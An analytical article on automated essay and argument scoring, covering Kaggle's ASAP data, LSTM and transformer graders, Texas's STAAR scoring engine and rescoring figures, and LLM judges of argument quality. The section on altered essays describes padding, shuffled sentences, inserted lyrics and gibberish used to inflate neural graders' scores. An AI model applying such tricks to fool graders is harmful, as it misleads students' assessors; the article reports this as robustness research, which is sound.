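Half of the sets, numbers 3 to 6, tested reading comprehension more than writing. Students answered a question about a passage, and the rubrics rewarded understanding of it. Set 6 asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed obstacles such as flammable gases, violent winds and a law against low-flying airships. Perelman, who had taken only one programming class, in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key words. Average answer lengths in sets 3 to 7 ranged from 99 to 173 words. The organisers had also removed all paragraph breaks, so no grader could consider how students divided their longer essays.

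In a later article, Perelman measured how closely scores tracked word count. *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018), from the Ohio legislature's Joint Education Oversight Committee, reports that length accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the automated graders' scores and up to just over 60% of the variance in human scores. Both maximums occurred on set 5. If the relationship is roughly linear, 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The two human readers' scores on that set correlated with each other at 0.75, so word count would have predicted a reader's score about as well as another reader's score did. Set 5 is also one of the sets on which the companies did best compared with the readers.

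The automated graders relied on length, a shortcut feature, more than human readers did, so a student who padded an answer would probably gain more from a grader than from a person. The committee asked whether relying on length was a defect, since human readers also reward it and a longer answer has room for more evidence. That is a reasonable point about answers written in good faith.

Shermis thought the best systems were ready to be a second reader in high-stakes tests, and possibly the first reader in low-stakes ones, once further validity studies had been done. He added that the systems could not yet tell whether a student had made a good argument.

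### A recurrent network that learns its own features

The published essays stayed in use after the dispute and became the standard dataset for research on automated scoring. The early graders trained on them still used hand-built features. EASE, an open-source program that came third in the Kaggle contest, measured length, parts of speech, word overlap with the prompt and the frequency of short word sequences, and fitted a regression to these features.

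In *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, Taghipour and Ng (2016) replaced these features with a neural network that works directly on the words. Their grader keeps the 4,000 most common words in the training essays and replaces the rest with a single unknown-word marker. It then turns each word into a list of 50 numbers, called a vector, which training adjusts so that words with similar effects on the score get similar numbers.

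A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the vectors in order. It carries a memory from word to word, and at each step it computes how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. The output at word $t$ is a vector $v_t$ of 300 numbers, which depends on that word and the ones before it. The program averages these outputs over all $M$ words and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

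$$\bar v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} v_t, \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot \bar v + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the mean squared error between $\hat y$ and the reference score $y$, rescaled to the same range. Scores on set 1 run from 2 to 12, so an output of 0.6 means a score of 8. If the reference score is 9, or 0.7 after rescaling, the squared error is 0.01.

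Taghipour and Ng trained a separate network for each prompt and tested it on essays it had not seen. The networks' average QWK was 0.746, against 0.705 for the better version of EASE. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks raised it to 0.761. Within each network, averaging the outputs across the essay mattered more than anything else they tried, and QWK fell to 0.540 when the network predicted the score from its last output alone. On set 8, which had the longest and fewest essays, the single LSTM scored 0.594 and EASE 0.617, so hand-built features still had an advantage where training data was scarce.

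None of these figures can be compared directly with the 0.814 that won the contest. Taghipour and Ng had no access to the contest's test essays, so they used part of the training set instead. The contest also averaged QWK across prompts with a formula that gives slightly higher values. The method of calculation can matter a great deal. When Taghipour and Ng pooled all eight prompts and calculated one QWK on a scale from 0 to 60, as another research team had done, their grader scored 0.987. Most of the essays had a maximum score of 3 or 4, so even a bad mistake was tiny on that scale.

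They also made the like-for-like comparison that Shermis and Hamner left out. The combined networks agreed with the first reader at 0.717 and with the second at 0.710, while the readers agreed with each other at 0.754. On set 2 the gap was much wider, with the networks below 0.70 and the readers at 0.81.

Taghipour and Ng recorded the network's predicted score after each successive word to see what it had learned. The network gave every essay a very low score for the first 50 words, then began to separate good writing from bad. Taghipour and Ng describe length as an appropriate indicator of quality. The network learned to use length from the training scores alone, whereas the designers of earlier graders had built it in by hand.

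### A fine-tuned transformer

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, replaced LSTMs in most later work. A transformer passes the text through many layers, and each layer updates each word's vector with information from other words, whereas an LSTM carries a memory from word to word. Developers first train the transformer on a very large amount of general text, so it needs far fewer scored essays to learn to score.

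Zhang, Su and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. The input is the rubric followed by the essay. As in any language model, the vector at the last position gives a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Zhang and colleagues keep only the numbers $z_0, \dots, z_K$ for the tokens that stand for scores, and turn them into probabilities:

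$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The grader gives the essay the score with the highest probability. In training, the loss for an essay with reference score $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\, D\!\left(\sum_k k\,p_k,\; y\right),$$

plus a small term that keeps the weight $\lambda$ near one half. The first part is low when the correct score has a high probability. The second part, $D$, grows with the distance between the average predicted score and the correct one.

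Suppose the correct score is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and two versions of the model each give it a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 4, and the other puts it on 0. The first part of the loss is 0.51 for both, since it depends only on the probability given to the correct score. But the average predictions are 3.4 and 1.8, and with the usual form of $D$ the penalties are 0.08 and 0.70. Training therefore discourages large errors more than small ones, much as QWK does.

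This grader predicts separate scores for ten traits, using an extended version of the ASAP data. Its average QWK was 0.697, compared with 0.646 for the same model fine-tuned only to write out the score and 0.689 for the best earlier system in the comparison. The grader did best on whether the essay kept to the prompt (0.778) and much worse on the writer's voice (0.634). Trait scores are harder to predict than overall scores, so 0.697 does not mean the transformer is worse than the 2016 LSTM.

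### Results on the old data and on ASAP 2.0

Progress in predicting overall scores on the original essays has been slow since 2016. The fine-tuned BERT model in Uto's comparison did about as well as the LSTMs, and the strongest grader he cites, at 0.817, is well below his estimate of the highest achievable score. Further gains on this dataset would be weak evidence of better grading of writing in general, because half its sets are short answers about a passage.

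*A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement, ASAP 2.0, which came into use in 2024. It has one consistent set of scoring criteria and includes the source texts and demographic data about the students, which the first dataset lacked. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) describes 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, all scored from 1 to 6. The essays average 363 words, about the same as those in sets 1 and 2 of the original.

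Kaggle held a second contest on this data in 2024. *Automated Essay Scoring 2.0*, one participant's description of their entry, reports that fine-tuned transformers running on two modest graphics processors reached a QWK of 0.821 on the final test set. That entry came 1,495th, so a QWK above 0.8 has evidently become routine for a grader trained on thousands of essays from the same source. The best prompted model that Kucia and colleagues tested, which had no such training, reached 0.601.

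### Prompts the grader has not seen

Nearly all of these figures come from graders tested on the prompts they were trained on. A school that sets a new prompt has no scored essays to train a grader on, and a grader trained on other prompts does much worse. In 2021, Robert Ridley and colleagues trained graders on seven of the ASAP prompts, tested them on the eighth, and repeated this for each prompt. The QWK of one neural network, which had reached about 0.76 on prompts it was trained on, fell to about 0.45.

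Much of what a network learns from a single prompt is vocabulary. Words such as "mast" and "winds" go with high scores on the question about airships, but they don't help with scoring a story about laughter. Ridley's team got the figure back up to about 0.67 by giving their network each word's part of speech instead of the word itself, and by bringing back hand-built measures of length, readability and sentence complexity. These measures help because they relate to scores in much the same way on every prompt, but they are also the features that students can most easily inflate.

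### Essays altered to test the graders

High agreement on ordinary essays did not show how neural graders would handle bad ones. In *Calling Out Bluff* (2020), Yaman Kumar and colleagues altered ASAP essays in ways a student might try. They repeated or shuffled sentences and inserted song lyrics, false statements and Wikipedia passages. They also submitted gibberish from Perelman's BABEL generator. The graders they tested included Taghipour and Ng's LSTM and a model based on BERT.

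Adding unrelated material, even when it made up a quarter of an essay, did not lower the scores and on average raised them. This may be because the LSTM averages its outputs over all the words, so an irrelevant paragraph changes the average only in proportion to its length. The extra words may also count in the essay's favour. A human reader would probably mark an essay down for song lyrics in the middle of an argument.

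In the same year, Yuning Ding and colleagues tested short-answer graders on nonsense ranging from random letters to real answers with their words shuffled. One of the most accurate graders at the time gave credit to as many as 60% of the shuffled answers. Many of these graders rely on whether the right words are present, and shuffling an answer doesn't remove any words.

Ding's team then added nonsense answers, labeled as worthless, to the training data. The retrained graders rejected far more of these answers but still accepted some. Retraining is a better remedy than a separate detector, such as the one ETS built to detect BABEL essays, because it changes the score itself. But the developer has to think of the trick first, and a student who finds a different one may get credit for it.

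## Computer scoring of the Texas state examination

ETS paired e-rater with human raters on the GRE, but Texas lets a computer program decide most scores without a human rater. Students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR, every year from third grade into high school. In 2023 the state redesigned the test to include far more written answers, with an essay in every reading test, and hired about 6,000 temporary scorers. It introduced an automated scoring engine that December and expected to need fewer than 2,000 scorers in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune. The state uses the results to grade schools from A to F, and a school that fails five years in a row must close or come under a state-appointed board.

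### How the engine learned to score

The engine comes from Cambium Assessment, a testing company. It measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features related to the meaning of the answer, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests. Cambium fits separate models for each question.

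Human scorers give an essay 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, meaning grammar and spelling. Two people read each essay and the state adds their scores, so an essay can earn 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. An essay with a zero for ideas also gets a zero for conventions. The engine imitates this arrangement with two models, one trained to predict the first reader's score and one the second's. Each model gives a probability for every score, and the engine works out how likely each total is. For a total of 2, the calculation is

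$$P(2) = P_1(0)P_2(2) + P_1(1)P_2(1) + P_1(2)P_2(0).$$

The essay receives the most probable total.

The first training data came from field tests, in which students answer trial questions that don't count. The agency gathered about 3,000 responses that people had scored twice. In spring 2024 Cambium retrained every model on a random sample of that season's answers and rescored all the responses, so that the engine would reflect how students wrote on the real test.

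Agency officials reject comparisons with ChatGPT because, they say, the engine only assigns scores and does not learn from one response to the next. The first difference is real, because the engine cannot generate text and its developers fit it to human scores on the question it marks. The second is weaker, because a chatbot's underlying model also stays fixed between updates, and Cambium did update the engine during the 2024 scoring, though deliberately and all at once. A grader that cannot generate text can still misscore essays, as e-rater did with the BABEL essays.

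### Which answers reach a human

An essay gets a zero without human review if it is blank, has eight words or fewer, is a refusal to answer, is mostly in Spanish, consists mainly of repeated text, or copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or question. About 10% of the 3.2 million essays in spring 2024 fell into these groups. In third grade, the share was nearly 16%. Only humans score essays on the Spanish version of the test.

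Three other groups of answers go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's:

- a random sample of about 10%, which the agency uses to monitor the engine;
- unusual answers, such as those with many words absent from the training data, or very short essays with high scores;
- answers with low confidence values.

The confidence value comes from another model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match a human's. Responses with confidence values in the lowest tenth go to human scorers. Because the original and retrained models each flagged their own lowest tenth, 16.5% of essays went to people. Humans decided 28.2% of the 9.7 million final scores, which include scores for short answers, and the engine decided the rest.

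The rule against repeated text blocks the trick that worked best on e-rater, though fewer than one Texas essay in 2,000 triggered it. Kevin Brown, who heads the state's association of school administrators, worried that a computer would not reward originality as people do, and the agency replied that the system does not penalise unusual answers. The check for unfamiliar words does little to address his concern. Human scorers gave a zero for ideas to between 97% and 100% of the essays it flagged, so it evidently catches gibberish, and an original essay in ordinary words would go to the engine unflagged.

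### Agreement with human scorers

The random sample provides the best evidence about the engine, because nobody chose the essays and the human scorers did not see the engine's scores. The ranges below cover the eight essay questions, one for each grade from 3 to 10.

| Engine against the two readers' total | Ideas (0–6) | Conventions (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.86–0.92 | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same score | 49–59% | 54–61% |
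| More than one point apart | 7–13% | 7–12% |

Every QWK is well above the usual threshold of 0.70, but that threshold is not demanding when the reference score is the sum of two readings. On the original scale for ideas, QWK was 0.73 to 0.84 between two readers, and 0.76 to 0.87 between the engine's models and the readers whose scores they were trained to reproduce. The engine had also been retrained and tested on about 17% of the essays in the sample, so the figures may slightly overstate its agreement with readers.

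For each of the seven student groups the agency checked, including students still learning English, the engine's average essay scores were within 0.04 of a standard deviation of the human average. The agency found no gap like the one between e-rater and human raters on essays from mainland China. On the low-confidence essays, QWK fell to between 0.38 and 0.76. The human readers also agreed with each other much less on these essays, so the confidence model seems to find essays that are hard to score.

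### The rise in zero scores

The first complaints were about a rise in scores of zero, which Lewisville superintendent Lori Rapp called a "drastic increase" after the December 2023 tests. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were getting zeros, depending on the grade level. Defender Network, a regional news outlet, reported that under automated scoring about 70% of high school students got a zero on the English I essay and about 80% on the English II essay. In spring 2023, when humans did all the scoring, the figure was one in four.

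The agency gave two explanations for the rise in zeros. The first is that the redesigned rubric gives a zero to answers without coherent structure or evidence, whereas previously only blank answers got one. That accounts for a rise since 2022 but not since spring 2023, when the new rubric already applied. The second is that most students who take the December test are retaking it after a low score. This is more convincing, since by Defender Network's figures half of the students retaking the test in spring 2023 got a zero from human scorers. It still doesn't explain the gap between 50% and 70% or 80%, which a harder question, a weaker group of students or the scoring engine could have caused.

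The spring 2024 sample is better evidence, and it favours the engine. Human scorers gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on each of the eight essay questions. In fifth grade, they gave zeros to 47% of essays, while the engine gave zeros to 38%. These figures leave out the automatic zeros. A human would also give a blank page a zero, but might give a higher score to a child who quotes most of a passage and adds a few good sentences.

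### What the rescoring requests show

Parents and school districts can ask for a human to rescore a test. The district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes, and a score cannot go down. Requests for the reading tests have risen steeply, according to a Texas Tribune story carried by KSAT, a San Antonio television station. The 2025 results come from a Dallas Morning News story that the Longview News-Journal ran as *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), when some reviews were unfinished.

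| Spring | Requests | Scores that rose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | over 13,300 | 21% |

Dallas says it asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers in 2024. That is more than the total for the whole state, so the two figures must be counts of different things.

Districts choose which tests to submit, so the results don't show that a fifth of all scores are too low. The fee gives districts a reason to pick tests that look underscored, and the school ratings give them a reason to pick students just below a cut-off. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Northside district says it used internal modelling to choose campuses. It submitted 60 tests from one school, and three reached a higher performance level. Somerset submitted four tests, and three scores rose. North East reviewed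 its scores and submitted none. Schools with less money may also submit fewer tests. The principal of a Dallas high school with many low-income families doubted that parents there would risk $50.

The selection also changed between years. In 2026 the state automatically rescored essays, at no charge, if the student was one point short of the next performance level. One district official said this had led the district to submit essays from students who were two points short instead. The fall from 28% to 21% is therefore not evidence that scoring improved, because districts may have been submitting less promising cases.

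Even a rate of 21% is unsurprising. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human readers gave different totals for ideas on 46% of essays on average. Since their average scores were close, the human total must have been higher in roughly half of those cases, or about one essay in five. When rescoring can only raise scores, the rate includes these cases but leaves out the equally common ones in which the human total was lower.

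In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted rose. A four-point rise can reflect a small change in judgment, because an essay that moves off zero for ideas also becomes eligible for points for conventions, and one more level from both readers on both traits adds four points. But the third-grade rate is so far above the 28% for all grades that scorers or the engine probably drew the line between zero and one in the wrong place on that question.

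#### The 58% figure

Of the scores that rose in 2026, computers had originally given 58% and humans 42%. Comparing their error rates requires knowing how many of the submitted responses each had scored. The engine scores well over half of all responses, but its share of those submitted could differ. The table gives the share of scores that would have risen under three assumptions, taking 13,300 rises among 64,489 requests.

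| Computer-scored share of requests | Rises among computer scores | Rises among human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the engine's share of all final scores in 2024. If districts had submitted responses in that proportion, human scores would have been nearly twice as likely to rise as computer scores. Districts may well have submitted a larger share of computer-scored responses, since many of the requests were made out of distrust of the engine. Even with the true share, the comparison would be unfair, because the state sends borderline essays to humans, and a second reader is most likely to disagree on those.

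### The agency's defence and the critics' case

The agency says that scoring every answer by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. It also says that fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading responses changed after review. The cost argument is strong, but the 0.5% figure is no better as an error rate than the 21%, because its denominator includes millions of responses that nobody rescored.

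A group of districts sued in 2024, arguing in part that automated scoring made the test invalid, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, had told the court that the low scores reflected a real decline in achievement. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent in the small district of Alpine, accepts that scores for writing vary, but objects that the state treats them as exact when it rates schools. Her criticism is fair whether a person or a machine does the scoring.

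Human-written rules can also fail on a large scale. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students in September 2026, after experts reviewed typed answers of a word or phrase. The scoring engine had not graded any of these answers. The correction raised about twice as many scores as all the year's rescoring requests.

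### What a random blind rescoring would add

A fair test would draw responses at random, hide the original score and who gave it, and allow the new score to be lower or higher. It would estimate how often scores across the state are wrong, and in which direction, instead of how often districts guess correctly. The agency's 10% sample does part of this, because it compares the engine with readers who cannot see its scores. But the sample cannot show whether the engine or the reader is closer to the right score when they differ.

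The agency could answer that question cheaply by having experts reread some of the sampled essays blind. Each essay already has an engine score and two human scores, so the agency could see which are closer to the experts' scores. A second random sample, drawn from the automatic zeros, would test the rules that currently get no human check. Repeating both checks every year would show whether coaching had begun to raise the engine's scores more than the experts'. The Brownsville district already uses tools with automated scoring in its test preparation.

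### Massachusetts and New Jersey

In 2025, a fault in Massachusetts's automated scoring system got past routine checks and gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, affecting an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were reviewing preliminary results. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a Lowell administrator rescored it as a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches. The state blamed a temporary technical issue.

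The article *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, instead says that Cambium developed the Massachusetts system. Boston.com's account of the investigation names Cognia, and so does Kang's *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, which links to a state page for a $36.5 million payment. Cognia was therefore almost certainly the contractor, though another company may have written the software.

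Kang also writes that people look at only 10% of the state's essays. If that 10% were a random sample, it would contain about 140 of the wrong scores among 75,000 essays, too few to change an average such as QWK much. The teacher found the problem because she knew her students' work and saw that individual scores made no sense.

In 2026, New Jersey introduced state tests that rely more on automated scoring, under a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium. Human scorers read the answers that the system flags. Steve Beatty, president of the state's teachers' union, objected that writing styles vary too much for a computer to score reliably and called for people to check the results. The change is smaller than the controversy suggests, because machines alone had already scored about 90% of the essays on the previous year's tests, according to a state spokesman quoted by ClassCloud, an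 education newsletter.

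## Datasets of rated arguments and what graders learn from them

Raters using school rubrics judge an argument together with spelling, structure and much else. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of language technology, collect ratings of arguments alone, often a sentence or two for or against a proposal, and use the ratings to train and test graders. What a grader learns depends on who gave the ratings and what question they answered. In one well-known dataset, three experts rated each argument on fifteen scales, while in another, ten crowd workers answered a single yes-or-no question about each argument.

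### Expert ratings on fifteen dimensions

In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed the literature on argumentation and drew up a taxonomy of argument quality. It has three main dimensions, eleven narrower ones and a rating for overall quality (summarised in Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, 2024). Three experts then applied the taxonomy to 320 arguments from online debates, ten for and ten against on each of 16 topics, to produce the Dagstuhl-15512 dataset.

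| Aspect | Main dimension | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: the premises are believable, relevant and enough to support the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: the argument helps people to settle the issue | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

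"Local" dimensions concern the step from premises to conclusion, and "global" ones concern the argument's place in a wider debate. An argument has local sufficiency if its premises are enough to support its conclusion. It has global sufficiency if it also rebuts the main counterarguments.

The experts rated each dimension low, medium or high. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is interpreted like kappa but works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It was 0.40 across all dimensions, with 0.45 for reasonableness, 0.44 for overall quality, 0.38 for cogency and 0.33 for effectiveness. These figures may overstate how well experts generally agree, because Wachsmuth's team chose the three experts from a group of seven for how well they agreed in a pilot study.

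Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, on appropriateness and global sufficiency, but probably for different reasons. The experts were unanimous on appropriateness for only 53 of the 304 texts they accepted as arguments, but on global sufficiency they were unanimous for 136, more than on any other dimension. Short arguments from online debates rarely answer objections, so the experts probably rated most of them low on global sufficiency, and agreement on a rating that nearly every text receives does little to raise α or kappa.

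### Crowd answers turned into a score

For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) at IBM gathered 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, mostly from crowd workers, and limited each to between 35 and 210 characters. Ten annotators judged each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. They also marked whether the argument was for or against the proposal. The researchers used hidden test questions about this second task to remove annotators who weren't reading carefully.

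To turn the yes-or-no answers into a score between 0 and 1, Gretz and colleagues gave each annotator $i$ a reliability $r_i$. This is the annotator's average kappa with other annotators who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The score is the share of total reliability that belongs to the people who answered yes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}} r_i}{\sum_{i} r_i}.$$

Suppose four people judge an argument, two with a reliability of 0.20 and two with 0.05. If the first two say yes and the others say no, the score is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, although only half of the judges said yes.

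The researchers checked the scores by showing new annotators pairs of arguments and asking which was better. Where the weighted score and a simple average favoured different arguments, the annotators sided with the weighted score 59% of the time. When two weighted scores were within 0.25 of each other, the higher-scoring argument won 66% of the time. When they were more than 0.75 apart, it always won, though fewer than 1% of pairs were that far apart. These percentages exclude pairs on which the annotators were too divided. A small gap in score is therefore only weak evidence that one argument is better than the other.

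### A convincing argument with a gap in it

In IBM's dataset, the argument "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt", which supports a ban on payday loans, has a perfect score of 1. The score is sensible given the question the annotators were asked, because the sentence is clear and relevant and a speaker could use it without changes.

No expert rated this argument on the Dagstuhl scales, but going by their definitions, it would probably get high ratings for clarity and relevance and a low one for local sufficiency. High interest rates might justify a cap on rates instead of a ban, and the argument doesn't cover where borrowers would go if payday lenders closed. It would also get a low rating for global sufficiency because it includes no replies to objections. A careful writer could fix both faults, but probably not within 210 characters.

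The two kinds of judgement still have a lot in common. Gretz and colleagues had three experienced annotators rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the Dagstuhl dimensions, without knowing the crowd's scores. Arguments in the top fifth of the crowd's scores had higher average ratings than those in the bottom fifth on every dimension. The gap was largest for global relevance (0.72 on a three-point scale) and effectiveness (0.64). A grader trained on the crowd's scores will therefore learn something about logical quality, but more about whether an argument is on topic and persuasive.

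### A model trained on the crowd's scores

Gretz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the scores. The model takes the topic and the argument, separated by a marker, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, as it did for Taghipour and Ng's essay grader. Gretz's team used 49 topics for training, 7 for tuning and the other 15 for testing, so the training and tuning data contained no arguments on the test topics.

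| Predictor | Correlation with the crowd's score |
|---|---|
| Length in characters | 0.21 |
| Regression on common words | 0.32 |
| LSTM | 0.44 |
| BERT, argument only | 0.51 |
| BERT, argument and topic | 0.52 |

Length is a much weaker shortcut here than in the school essays from the 2012 competition, at least partly because the arguments had a tight length limit. Adding the topic to BERT's input raised the correlation by only 0.01. The topic is obvious from most arguments, but the small gain also suggests that the model relies mainly on general signs of a good argument.

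BERT's correlation of 0.52 is low compared with the figures for essay graders, but disagreement among annotators also limits how high it could be. Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten annotators into two groups of five and found that the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. The standard formula for combining ratings puts the reliability of all ten at 2 × 0.42/1.42, or 0.59. By Uto's reasoning, a perfect grader would then correlate with the crowd's score at √0.59, or about 0.77. A new group of five annotators would reach √(0.42 × 0.59), or about 0.50, and a single annotator only about 0.27. If annotators err independently, BERT predicts the score from ten crowd workers about as well as five new workers would, and much better than one would.

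When the researchers tested BERT only on arguments with scores in the top or bottom tenth, the correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.73. They regard this as a sign of a good model, but it is weak evidence because leaving out the middle of a scale raises almost any correlation.

### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 as raters

A language model can rate arguments without any such training. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues were among the first to test LLM judges on argument quality, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Later models have replaced both, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the problems of method remain.

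The researchers gave each model the Dagstuhl arguments with a definition of one dimension at a time, and repeated every prompt at least three times. Each model's repeated ratings agreed with each other far more than the experts' ratings did, with an α of up to 0.99 for PaLM 2 against 0.40 for the experts. The researchers took this as a sign of potential reliability, but asking one model the same question three times is more like asking one person three times than asking three people. They acknowledge they haven't shown that repeated runs can replace different annotators.

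To compare the models with people, the researchers kept only the arguments on which all three experts gave the same rating. Even on these easier cases, agreement varied widely. PaLM 2 reached an α of 0.71 with the experts on appropriateness and global relevance, but at most 0.25 on cogency. With all four versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts was negative on cogency, local sufficiency and global sufficiency, the dimensions that come closest to measuring whether the reasoning holds up.

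GPT-3.5's ratings for cogency were no substitute for an expert's, but a negative α doesn't have to mean that it ranked good arguments below bad ones. It tended to rate arguments medium with one set of instructions and high with another. If the experts had rated most of these arguments low, a model that rated them all medium would get a negative α.

The study also claims that PaLM 2 can improve human annotation, because adding five of its ratings to the experts' three raised α from 0.40 to 0.50. Adding only one lowered α to 0.37. The rise with more ratings probably comes from agreement among PaLM 2's own ratings, since each extra one adds more near-identical pairs.

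### Pairwise comparisons by twelve open models

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 downloadable models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. They used a dataset of 1,271 arguments in which crowd workers had made 13,952 comparisons on each of the three main aspects of the taxonomy. The models made the same comparisons, answering "A", "B" or "Tie", and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn both sets of choices into scores.

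Llama-70B, from Meta, came closest to the human choices when the prompt included three worked examples for each topic.

| Aspect | Same choice as the crowd worker | If the answer were always "A" | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 53.0% | 48.3% | 0.47 |
| Rhetoric | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.48 |
| Dialectic | 53.0% | 46.8% | 0.47 |

Llama-70B matched the crowd only five to seven percentage points more often than always picking the first argument would have. The correlations are better evidence that it had learned something, because always picking the first argument gives a correlation of only about 0.1. Each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so errors in individual choices partly cancel out in the Bradley-Terry scores. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49 for Llama-70B, which they call moderate. Random answers get 0.29 by their calculation instead of about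 0, so their figure isn't comparable with kappas from other studies.

Raw agreement was misleading for two of the other models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, which tended to choose whichever argument came second. With worked examples, Olmo2-7B made the same choice as the crowd worker on 45% of pairs and Mistral-22B on 43%, yet their scores correlated slightly negatively with the human scores. Olmo2-7B was almost useless even though it gave identical answers in all three runs of every comparison.

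Because the results for the three aspects were nearly identical, Ocampo and colleagues conclude that none was harder to judge than the others. A halo effect in the ratings from either Llama-70B or the crowd workers could also explain the similarity.

The dataset has only one crowd worker's answer for each pair, so nobody can tell how often two people would have agreed or how close 53% is to the best achievable result. The largest models agreed closely with each other. Scores from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B correlated with Llama-70B's at 0.83, while each model's scores correlated with the human scores at less than 0.5. Noise in the crowd's answers explains some of this difference. The models may also share preferences that people don't have, in which case a second model used as a check would catch few of the first one's mistakes.

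### Debate speeches

The arguments in these datasets are very short. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on longer texts, using 631 opening debate speeches averaging 614 words. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, its system for debating people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and Project Debater and other automated systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

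The stronger LLM judges ranked the speeches much as people did. When a model replaced one member of each pair of human raters, some models agreed with the remaining rater as well as the original partner had. For five of the strongest judges, the average scores for each of the eight sources of speeches correlated with the human averages at 0.85 to 0.92. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly.

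But the strong judges also gave lower scores than people did, mostly to speeches by machines. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the judges may be more decisive, and note that the human score for each speech averages 15 people, which smooths out extreme views. But averaging can't raise the mean for a whole group of speeches, so it doesn't explain why the judges were harsher.

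The harshness doesn't matter for picking the best of several speeches, since that requires only the ranking. But a pass mark of 3 would fail many speeches that people consider acceptable.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges chosen for this test rated them above the expert debaters' speeches, and the researchers say that current models may surpass people at this kind of writing. No person rated the new speeches, though the claim may well be true. The judges' earlier agreement with human raters was on speeches by human debaters and by systems no more advanced than GPT-2. GPT-4.1's speeches have neat paragraphs, a clear opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches are transcripts of people talking. The researchers accept that a preference for style may have raised the scores. Human raters would have settled the question fairly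 cheaply.

### Ranking arguments by attack and defence

All these graders judge each text by its wording. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, propose ranking the arguments in a debate by how well they survive each other's attacks. A language model scores how strongly each argument $i$ attacks each other argument $j$, from 0 to 1, and these scores form a table $W$. An argument $k$ defends $j$ if it attacks one of $j$'s attackers, and multiplying $W$ by itself gives the strength $D_{kj}$ of that defence. With the settings in the main experiments, each argument's score is

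$$s_j = \frac{1 + 0.6\sum_k D_{kj}\,s_k}{1 + \sum_i W_{ij}\,s_i}.$$

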